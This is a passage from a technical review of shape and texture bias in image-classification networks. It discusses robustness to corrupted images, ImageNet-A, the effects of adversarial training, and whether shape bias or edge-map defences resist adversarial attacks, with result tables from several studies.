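An average over many corruptions can also hide cases in which texture is the better cue. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using a subset of ImageNet with 64 classes of animals and 64 of artifacts, such as cups and chairs. Each class has about 1,300 photographs.

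They trained two ResNet-50 networks on these photographs. For the shape network, they replaced half the training images with edge maps or with maps that highlight the least repetitive parts of the image. For the texture network, they replaced half with shuffled photographs. They then repeated the comparison with AugMix, which uses nine alterations. One version used only changes of colour and contrast, which disturb surface appearance and so should push a network towards shape. Another used only the remaining alterations (shifts, shears and rotations), which disturb shape more than texture. A third used all nine. The table gives accuracy in percent.

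| Corruption | Shape network | Texture network | AugMix, colour only | AugMix, spatial only | AugMix, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 | 52.7 | 43.0 | 56.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 52.6 |
| Contrast | 41.7 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 63.3 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| Elastic stretching | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
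| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

The shape network did better on average and on 10 of the 15 corruptions. The texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic stretching, although its lead on defocus blur was only 0.3 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that blur and stretching distort an object's shape, as Shi and colleagues also suggest for blur.

Much of the same pattern could come from the resemblance between training and test images that Mintun and colleagues described. The spatial version of AugMix, which often overlays shifted copies of a photograph, leads by 16 points on motion blur. The colour version, which includes automatic contrast adjustment, leads by 24 points on the contrast corruption. Qiu and colleagues also note that the texture network may do well on some corruptions because they are closer to its training images. The experiment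 shows that neither kind of training is best for every corruption, but it doesn't show that shape or texture is the reason.

Whether shape or texture was more useful also depended on the type of object. Qiu and colleagues trained further networks on shape images alone or texture images alone, using all 128 classes, and tested each on the same kind of image. For artifacts, shape gave 72% accuracy and texture 64%. For animals, shape gave 68% and texture 75%. On corrupted images, shape was far ahead for artifacts, 33% against 20%, and slightly behind for animals, 24% against 26%. This makes sense, since a cup needs a certain form to work, while a horse and a zebra have much the same outline.

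Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls as shape bias rises, perhaps partly because many ImageNet classes are closely related animals. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that a scheme grouping ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories puts 110 classes under dog and only one under knife. Telling dog breeds apart probably depends more on surface details, such as coat and markings, than telling a knife from a bottle does. On a test set with more tools and furniture, accuracy might fall less as shape bias rises.

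Qiu and colleagues concluded that a network should use different cues for different images. Their method, STAR, gives one network three output branches, trained with the three sets of AugMix alterations, and learns how much weight to give each branch for each image. It gave the most weight to the texture branch on blurred photographs and to the shape branch on pixelated ones. STAR's mean corruption error was 57.4, compared with 61.3 for ordinary AugMix and 60.7 for a version of STAR with three identical branches. The gain over identical branches is modest, but it suggests that adapting the cue to each image helps, which a fixed level of shape bias does not allow.

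### Naturally hard photographs

ImageNet-A tests robustness with 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its collectors chose photographs that standard networks misclassify, often with high confidence. People have called these images "natural adversarial examples".

In Gavrikov and Keuper's pool, only strongly texture-biased networks classified a significant share of these photographs correctly. The best, torchvision V2, scored 16.7% with a shape bias of 0.17. The network trained only on stylized images scored 2.4%, and no adversarially trained network scored higher. But texture bias didn't guarantee a high score, since the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored only 6.4%.

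Clean accuracy is a likely confounder. The nine networks with a clean accuracy above 79% were the only ones of the 48 to score more than 7% on ImageNet-A. All nine were trained with modern recipes, which differ from ordinary training in many ways, so their preference for texture may not have contributed to their higher scores.

The comparison with the baseline is also unfair, because the collectors chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. This probably explains why the original ResNet-50 scored 0.03%, while another ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the one with an attack budget of zero, scored 1.85%.

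Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that texture bias causes the errors on ImageNet-A, because the photographs contain textures that networks associate with the wrong class. For example, several photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified as honeycomb contain similar repeating patterns, though the objects in them are unrelated to honeycombs.

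To test this more widely, they needed to identify the texture in each photograph. They first ran 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures, such as "grid" and "fluffy", through a network and recorded which object classes it assigned to each texture. They then gave each photograph the texture whose typical output was closest to the network's output for that photograph. By this method, more than 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs had a texture other than the one most common in their true class. In up to 60%, the texture was the most common one in the class the network had wrongly chosen, but not in the true class. Eight networks gave similar results.

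These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method infers the texture from the network's own answer. If a network classifies a photograph as a honeycomb for any reason, its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, and the method will probably identify such a texture in the photograph. The 90% figure is also unsurprising, since picking one of the 56 textures at random would give a mismatch about 98% of the time. Hoak and colleagues checked the method with ten graduate students, who chose the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the students looked at ordinary ImageNet photographs, not the hard ones.

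The two studies' findings are compatible because Hoak and colleagues examined which photographs a given network gets wrong, while Gavrikov and Keuper compared accuracy across networks. Misleading textures could cause many of a network's errors even if the most accurate networks prefer texture, because those networks may have learned to tell similar textures apart or to use other cues as well. Hoak and colleagues didn't choose their networks to differ in shape bias, so their results can't show that a more shape-biased network would make fewer of these errors.

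The explanations do conflict. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A may have more to do with shape, and that a network needs some texture bias to overcome them, while Hoak and colleagues blame texture. Li and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of cue-conflict images with different labels. These networks offer a small test because they differ little in clean accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the network with texture labels scored 2.25%, the one with shape labels 3.03%, and the one with both 3.39%. These results slightly favour Hoak and colleagues' explanation over the trend in the larger pool, but the differences are less than a seventh of the gap between torchvision V2 and the baseline.

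## Why does adversarial training make networks rely more on shape?

Adversarial training can more than triple a ResNet-50's shape bias, even though researchers designed it to defend networks against attack, not to increase shape bias. The most likely reason is that it teaches a network to ignore faint, fine detail, which carries much of an object's texture. The network seems to use coarse shape somewhat better after this training, but much of the rise in shape bias occurs because it can no longer use texture as well. Its accuracy on corrupted photographs also usually falls.

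### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the error that remains after an attacker has changed each image in the most harmful way the perturbation budget allows. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, write this as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

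min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its label and θ the network's weights. The perturbation δ comes from S, the set of changes within the budget, and f(x + δ; θ) is the network's output for the changed image. The loss ℓ measures how wrong that output is. Suppose the loss on a photograph of a cat is 0.2, and the worst allowed perturbation raises it to 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the 0.2, while adversarial training adjusts them to lower the 2.3.

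Nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly, so each training step approximates it. The step holds the weights fixed and runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, on every photograph in a small batch. It then computes the loss on the attacked photographs, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this loss. The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights.

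Two kinds of budget are common. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel. An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

### Early tests on small datasets

Zhang and Zhu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixel images). For each dataset, they trained one network normally and nine adversarially, using various attacks and perturbation budgets.

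They first compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's confidence in a class. To reduce visual noise, they averaged the maps from 100 noisy copies of each image. The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparse and mostly followed the object's contours, while the standard networks' maps were scattered. This suggests that the adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, but adversarial training also reduces a network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which is what saliency maps measure. The maps might therefore look cleaner even if the network used shape no more than before.

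The accuracy tests are more informative. Zhang and Zhu altered the test images in three ways that the networks had not trained on. They stylized them, shuffled pieces of them, and "saturated" them, which pushes every pixel value v towards 0 or 1:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2v − 1) × |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2

At a saturation level p of 2, the image is unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1,024, where the image is almost pure black and white. Much of the texture is gone by then, but the contours remain and are sharper.

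The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the networks. Except for clean accuracy, each score is computed only on images that the network classified correctly before they were altered. The adversarially trained networks shown used L-infinity budgets in training.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Stylized | Saturated (level 1,024) | Shuffled (4 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 72.0 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 24.9 |
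| Tiny ImageNet, underfitted | 60.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 23.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial, 1/255 | 69.4 | 18.3 | 10.8 | 23.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial, 8/255 | 54.4 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 16.1 |
| Caltech-256, standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Caltech-256, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 23.1 | 33.4 |
| Caltech-256, adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Caltech-256, adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 51.9 | 20.1 |

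On stylized Tiny ImageNet, the standard network scored 7.25% and all nine adversarially trained networks scored between 15% and 21%. The adversarially trained networks also did much better than the standard one on saturated images and usually worse on shuffled ones, as we would expect if they rely more on shape and less on texture.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so perhaps any weaker network would show the same pattern. To check, Zhang and Zhu underfitted a network on ordinary images so that its clean accuracy was close to that of some adversarially trained networks. On stylized images it did no better than the standard network, and on Caltech-256 it did worse, so low clean accuracy can't explain the adversarial networks' gains on stylized images. But on shuffled Caltech-256 images, the underfitted network scored 18 points below the standard network, compared with 31 points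 below for the network adversarially trained at a budget of 8/255. The drop on shuffled images therefore overstates how much less the adversarial networks relied on texture.

### Larger networks and other architectures

These datasets are small, and the result might not carry over to ImageNet. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, therefore adversarially trained three architectures on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3. Shape bias rose from 0.26 to 0.65 in AlexNet, from 0.25 to 0.66 in GoogLeNet and from 0.22 to 0.70 in ResNet-50. The size of AlexNet's rise is uncertain, because Geirhos and colleagues measured 0.43 for a standard AlexNet. Clean accuracy fell by 17 to 26 points.

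The team also found that adversarial training made the first-layer filters visibly smoother, with less variation between neighbouring values. In AlexNet, this helped the first layer block fine noise. Adding noise to an image made the standard network's feature maps rougher but hardly changed those of the adversarially trained network. A measure of filter roughness, averaged over all layers, fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. It rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, so a network can have a strong shape bias without smoother filters throughout.

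If shape bias generally protected networks against corruption, these networks should have done well on ImageNet-C. Chen and colleagues tested each pair of networks only on photographs whose clean versions both had classified correctly. Each entry below gives the standard network's accuracy in percent, then the adversarially trained network's.

| Corruption | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
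| Gaussian noise | 10.8 → 56.0 | 56.4 → 26.6 | 45.7 → 33.6 |
| Glass blur | 22.5 → 42.9 | 22.4 → 42.8 | 24.9 → 50.9 |
| Fog | 27.7 → 1.6 | 65.2 → 12.0 | 64.5 → 3.7 |
| Contrast | 18.1 → 1.9 | 79.0 → 22.3 | 61.5 → 3.4 |
| JPEG compression | 72.7 → 87.5 | 80.7 → 83.9 | 82.7 → 86.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

All three networks gained a similar amount of shape bias, but only AlexNet became more accurate on average. The adversarially trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 failed almost completely on images with fog or low contrast, even though an object in light fog keeps its outline. What they had learned about shape did not help them recognize faint shapes.

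Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to L2 and L-infinity budgets, three sizes of ResNet, and XCiT, a family of transformers. They measured how often a network named the shape in cue-conflict images. Adversarial training raised this rate in ResNet-50 from 17% to 44% with an L2 budget of 3, and to 43% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. ResNet-18 and a wider ResNet-50 gave similar results. In the smallest XCiT, the rate rose from 26% to 47%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on how the budget limits the attack, or on convolution.

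At budgets that gave about the same clean accuracy, networks trained with L-infinity attacks did better than those trained with L2 attacks on images with only fine detail, but worse on images with only coarse detail. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy on low-contrast images, from 84% to about 30% in ResNet-50 and from 99% to 48% in the smallest XCiT.

### Bigger budgets, stronger shape bias

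The adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's pool differ only in the attack used in training, so they can be compared directly. The table shows the networks trained against L-infinity attacks, with ordinary training listed as an attack budget of zero. The coarse-detail score is accuracy on photographs with their finer detail removed, divided by clean accuracy.

| Budget (in steps of 1/255) | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Retained accuracy, ImageNet-C | Stylized, 16 categories (%) | Coarse-detail score |
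|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 0.54 | 34.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 0.54 | 43.9 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 0.54 | 44.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 0.54 | 45.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 0.53 | 43.3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 0.53 | 40.0 | 0.78 |

Shape bias rises at every step. Because so little else changes between the networks, this is strong evidence that adversarial training causes the rise. Shape bias still remains below the human score of 0.96. Lu and colleagues likewise found that an adversarially trained network had less shape bias than the networks trained on their visual diet, and much less than people.

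Accuracy on ImageNet-C falls roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, so retained accuracy, the ratio of the two, barely changes. But that ratio may understate the harm, because a weaker network classifies mainly the easier photographs correctly when they are clean, and those are probably also easier to classify when corrupted. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks on the same photographs, and their ResNet-50 lost 8 points.

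### Attacks, texture and fine detail

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper offer an explanation based on the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up an image. Attacks work partly by altering the fine patterns, which makes them unreliable, so a network trained on attacked images learns to depend on coarser ones. Fur, scales and fabric consist largely of fine patterns, while an object's overall form needs coarse ones. The network therefore loses much of the texture information and more often answers by shape when texture and shape conflict.

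Zhang and Zhu's results fit this. When they removed the high frequencies (fine detail) from Caltech-256 photographs, the standard network kept 15.8% of its correct answers, the underfitted one 14.5% and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. When they removed the low frequencies (coarse structure), the figures were 16.5%, 17.6% and 3.6%, in the same order. They also trained a network against an attack that shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values. In a numerical comparison, its saliency maps behaved more like a standard network's than like those of a network trained on pixel attacks. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the attack alters, and training on worst-case images alone may not produce it.

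This explanation also accounts for some of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose on ImageNet-C. According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), fog and changes in contrast mainly affect coarse waves, which these networks depend on. In its experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. A simpler explanation for the contrast result may be that lowering the contrast turns large differences between pixels into small ones, which adversarial training teaches a network to disregard.

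Results on noise are harder to explain. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 worse on Gaussian noise, although AlexNet coped well. Noise is strong in the fine waves, so a network that doesn't use them should cope well. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training also made networks worse on uniform noise. They suggest that it harms accuracy on any images whose mix of coarse and fine waves differs greatly from that of ordinary photographs, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain all their results.

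Coarse detail and shape bias are also less closely linked than the explanation implies. Across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, the coarse-detail score and shape bias have a rank correlation of 0.66. But the network trained only on stylized images has the highest shape bias and a lower coarse-detail score than the baseline, so a network can favour shape without depending on coarse waves. In the table above, the coarse-detail score rises from 0.62 to 0.73 at the smallest budget, then by only another 0.05 at larger budgets, while shape bias nearly doubles. A shift to coarser waves might explain the first increase in shape bias, but something else probably contributes to the later ones.

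*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes networks trained only on images without fine detail. These networks relied on coarse, low-frequency patterns but had no resistance to attack, so adversarial training must do more than teach a network to manage without fine detail.

### Which waves does a network need?

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise at chosen levels of detail to ImageNet photographs, which they had turned grey and reduced to 20% contrast. The noise in each image filled one of seven bands, each an octave wide (a doubling, such as from 20 to 40 waves across the image). Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories. If noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer either depends on that band or at least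 cannot ignore it.

For each band, the team found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and measured its width at half its height:

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ

where σ is the curve's standard deviation in octaves. People had a bandwidth of 1.0 octave. The networks ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 6.0, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that people can ignore because it is too coarse or too fine therefore still disrupts networks.

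Networks with narrower bands tended to be more shape-biased. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding the centre of the band and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. Adversarial training doesn't follow this trend. It widens the band but raises shape bias, so it must increase shape bias in some way other than making the band narrower and more like the human one. The wide band also shows that learning to recognise objects without fine detail does not make a network immune to fine noise.

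Part of the widening could come from the test itself. Adversarially trained networks do badly at low contrast, and if a network scores below 50% before any noise is added, every frequency band looks critical. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test, measuring accuracy relative to each network's accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. They also used all 1,000 classes and all 50,000 validation images in each condition, compared with about 30 images in the original. The critical band still widened, from 5.7 octaves with a budget of zero to between 7.4 and 10.5 in the L-infinity series, but it did not widen steadily as the budget grew.

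The retest found weaker links between the band and performance. Subramanian and colleagues had reported that the band's three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack among adversarially trained networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the centre of the band did not correlate with performance on any of their benchmarks. They also found that a wider band was associated with higher accuracy under attack among adversarially trained networks but lower accuracy among the rest. They concluded that the band is mostly a poor explanation of generalization.

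Their measurements also cast doubt on the link between bandwidth and shape bias. The networks trained with modern recipes have narrow bands, 3.7 to 4.7 octaves, but little shape bias, while the adversarially trained L-infinity networks have much wider bands and much more shape bias. Across these two groups, shape bias rises with bandwidth, which is the opposite of the trend Subramanian and colleagues found, so the link seems to depend on which models are compared.

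### More use of shape, or only less texture?

Shape bias can rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers, but here the number of shape answers rose too. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper report that ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 17% of images before adversarial training and about 44% after. These are percentages of the images, not of the answers that matched either shape or texture. They seem to include the 80 images in which shape and texture agree, but those make up only 6% of the set and can't account for the increase.

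Even so, a network could give more shape answers without recognising shape any better, because a weakened texture cue no longer overrides the shape. Images with no natural texture are a better test. On silhouettes, the same ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 48% to about 60%, compared with 75% for people. Chen and colleagues found an even larger relative gain on their own silhouettes, from 4% to 22%, and accuracy on photographs reduced to pure black and white rose from 17% to 54%. But on edge drawings, ResNet-50 improved only from 24% to 26%, while people scored 87%. Adversarial training seems to improve the use of an object's coarse form, which a filled silhouette preserves, but to do little for thin contours. The frequency explanation would predict this pattern.

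The gain also seems to come at small budgets. In the L-infinity series, accuracy on stylized images rises from 34% to 44% at the smallest budget, stays near that level up to a budget of 4/255 and then falls to 40%, while shape bias keeps climbing. Zhang and Zhu's mildest adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet likewise raised accuracy on stylized images from 7% to 18% and lowered it by less than two points on the 4 × 4 shuffled ones. Mild adversarial training may therefore make networks use shape somewhat more and texture only slightly less, while stronger training mostly reduces their use of texture. The stylized scores don't measure shape use alone, though, because the networks trained with large budgets are also worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

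After adversarial training, the smallest XCiT transformer favored shape more often but became worse at recognizing objects by it. Its shape answers on cue-conflict images rose from 26% to 47%, but its accuracy fell from 58% to 49% on stylized images and from 38% to 32% on edge drawings. Kim and colleagues, who used new test images and a different score, found no significant change in shape preference among adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and no increase in their use of shape or texture.

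The changes inside the networks don't look like a simple switch from texture to shape either. Chen and colleagues matched individual units to the concepts that best described their responses. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 34% more units that responded to textures and twice as many that responded to colours, but 20% fewer that responded to whole objects. They then switched off units in AlexNet one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. The texture units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers in the standard network, but about equally for both in the adversarially trained one. These units often responded to simple patterns such as stripes and edges, which can belong to an outline as easily as to a surface.

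## Does a stronger shape bias protect a network against attack?

Adversarial training makes networks both harder to attack and more shape-biased, but raising shape bias in other ways gives little protection. Among the networks Gavrikov and Keuper compared, the one with the strongest shape bias has the lowest accuracy under attack. Networks that classify images from their edges resist some attacks, though probably because edge detection can filter out small changes. Many reports of larger gains are based on tests with weak attacks, or with attacks that researchers had not adapted to the defence.

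### Same shape bias, different resistance

Gavrikov and Keuper attacked all 48 of their ResNet-50 networks with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 0.5/255. The table lists ten of them in order of shape bias, with accuracy in percent.

| Network | Shape bias | Clean | Attacked | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 0.50 |
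| Baseline | 0.21 | 76.2 | 18.4 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.01 | 0.22 | 75.7 | 30.6 | 0.40 |
| Shape labels on cue-conflict images | 0.28 | 76.2 | 25.2 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.1 | 0.28 | 74.8 | 53.8 | 0.72 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 0.35 | 74.6 | 22.5 | 0.30 |
| Noise training | 0.51 | 67.2 | 48.3 | 0.72 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
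| Adversarial training, L2 budget 5 | 0.69 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 0.96 |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 12.3 | 0.20 |

The network trained only on stylized images scored 12.3%, the lowest of all 48. Its poor clean accuracy explains part of this, but it also kept slightly less of that accuracy under attack than the baseline. The torchvision V2 network is more texture-biased than the baseline, yet it was more than twice as accurate under attack.

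Of two networks with a shape bias of 0.28, the one trained with shape labels scored 25.2% and the one given mild adversarial training scored 53.8%. Adversarial training seems to produce much of its resistance to attack before shape bias changes much. The smallest L2 budget raised accuracy under attack by about 12 points, while shape bias rose only from 0.21 to 0.22. This suggests that the resistance does not come mainly from shape bias.

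The best evidence for shape bias is still Li and colleagues' comparison of labels, in which a network trained on shape labels scored about 8 points higher under attack than one trained on texture labels. Training on both ordinary and stylized images also helps a little. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained this way did better under a three-step attack than one trained on ordinary images alone, and Gavrikov and Keuper also found a gain (22.5% against 18.4%). But training on stylized images alone raised shape bias far more and lowered accuracy under attack, so shape bias is unlikely to explain the gain from mixing.

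### How weak the test was

A network that scores 39.9% in this test is not robust by the usual standard, because tests on ImageNet commonly allow changes of 4/255, eight times the limit here. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) used that larger limit in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, and ten steps of projected gradient descent reduced their ordinary network's accuracy from 76.4% to 0%. The torchvision V2 network would probably also score close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper chose a small limit because networks without adversarial training are so easy to attack.

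Their attack may also have been weaker than its budget allowed. Each step was 2/255, four times the budget, so a step generally pushed a pixel all the way to one limit or the other. A search with smaller steps might have found more errors.

### Why attacked accuracy peaks and then falls

The table shows how accuracy under attack rises and then falls as shape bias grows among the networks trained with L-infinity budgets.

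| Training budget (in steps of 1/255) | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8 | 18.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7 | 65.1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 0.96 |

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that shape bias may limit how well a network can resist attack, and that a balance of shape and texture works best. They also warn that the top performers are all adversarially trained, which could make the correlation spurious.

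Retained accuracy suggests that the network trained at 8/255 scored lower simply because it was already much worse on clean photographs, and attacked accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, compared with almost 9 for the network trained at 0.5/255. Retained accuracy may make a weak network look more robust than it is, but the fall from 66.4% to 52.6% is still no evidence that too much shape bias makes a network easier to attack. With a test budget of 4/255, attacked accuracy would probably peak for a network trained with a larger budget and therefore a stronger shape bias.

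### A larger pool and a stronger set of attacks

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, reaches a more favourable conclusion about shape. They tested 144 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use the model's internals. The attack budgets were 0.25, 0.5 and 1/255, again far below the usual ones. They compared accuracy under attack with 105 measures, some of similarity to human or animal vision and others of performance on particular tasks.

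Average similarity to human behaviour accounted for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy under attack at the smallest budget and almost none at the largest. But among the individual task measures, shape bias and the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images were still two of the most strongly correlated with robustness at a budget of 1/255. Hoak and colleagues conclude that models that classify by shape will be more robust.

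The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion, because the pool includes adversarially trained models. Adversarial training raises both quantities, so a few such models could produce the correlation even if the other models showed none. Hoak and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for the other models. In Gavrikov and Keuper's pool, the 33 networks without adversarial training showed no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack. Hoak and colleagues also mapped all 144 models by their scores on the 105 measures and found that the robust ones formed one tight cluster. A shared training method would produce such a cluster whether or not shape bias contributed to robustness.

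### One pattern for every photograph

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested the four networks from the original stylized-training experiment with a different kind of attack, which adds the same faint pattern to every photograph. For each network, they computed a pattern to cause as many errors as possible across ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, with a main budget of 10/255. They then tried each pattern on the other networks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with shape bias from Gavrikov and Keuper.

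| Network | Shape bias | Clean | Pattern made for the standard network | Pattern made for the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 76.7 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Mixed | 0.35 | 74.6 | 36.7 | 8.3 |
| Stylized-only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 7.7 |

The stylized-only network retained 0.86 of its clean accuracy against the pattern made for the standard network, so testing with that pattern alone would make it seem robust. Against a pattern made for it, the network retained 0.13, barely more than the standard network's 0.10. Stylized training shifts the features that a network is vulnerable to, as Co and colleagues put it, without removing the vulnerability. An attacker who tailored the changes to each photograph could do at least as much damage under the same limit on the size of the changes, since they could always use the shared pattern.

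The team also averaged the predictions of the standard, mixed and stylized-only networks. This kept clean accuracy at 76.0% and raised the worst attacked accuracy to 20.4%. But they tested the combination only with patterns made for single networks. A pattern made for the combination might lower accuracy much more.

### Edge maps as a defence

Another approach gives the network shape information directly, in the form of an edge map. The reasoning is that an attack limited to small pixel changes can't easily create or erase a strong edge.

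In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) added an edge map to each image as an extra input channel and trained networks on attacked images. At test time, the system replaces the old edge map with one recomputed from the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, an adversarially trained network without edges scored 45.0% and the full system scored 66.1%. At 32/255, the scores were 5.6% and 39.2%.

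These gains are hard to trust because the main attack did not account for the fresh edge map. It altered the photograph and the old edge map together, and the system then replaced the altered map with the fresh one. When Borji left the altered map in place, the same network scored only 15.5% at 8/255.

Edge detection also creates a more general problem for testing. Projected gradient descent relies on how a small change in each pixel affects the network's error, but the Canny detector marks each pixel as either edge or not edge. Suppose it marks an edge wherever the difference in brightness exceeds 0.50, and at some pixel the difference is 0.52. Lowering this to 0.51 has no effect on the edge map, so the attack finds no useful direction, although lowering it to 0.49 would erase the edge. The attack therefore misses a harmful change that is small enough for it to make, a problem called gradient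 masking.

A network is robust only if no change within the budget causes an error. An attack may fail because its search was poor, so accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst one. Researchers therefore need to adapt the attack to the defence, for example by using a smooth approximation of the edge detector to choose the direction of each step. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models designed to imitate the first stage of the visual cortex, because gradient masking kept AutoAttack from running on them. They suspect that earlier work overestimated how robust such models are.

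Borji tried two adapted attacks on small datasets. Each targeted a separate classifier that used a learned imitation of the Canny edge detector. The altered images fooled the classifier with the imitation but mostly failed against the one that used Canny itself. Borji took this as evidence of robustness, but it has the same weakness as testing the stylized-only network with a pattern made for another network.

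### What an adapted attack found

In a more demanding test, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on edge maps alone and attacked the whole system, using a smooth approximation of Canny to guide the attack. They compared Canny with a learned edge detector and with their own Robust Canny, which filters out weak changes in brightness before detecting edges. The table gives accuracy in percent as the attack takes more steps. The attack budgets are 25/255 for Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

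| Dataset | Method | Clean | 1 step | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Learned edges | 90.2 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | Canny edges | 88.3 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Fashion MNIST | Robust Canny edges | 87.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial training | 87.0 | 79.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 76.4 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
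| ImageNet | Robust Canny and learned edges | 64.1 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 55.5 | 39.6 | 30.5 | 30.2 |

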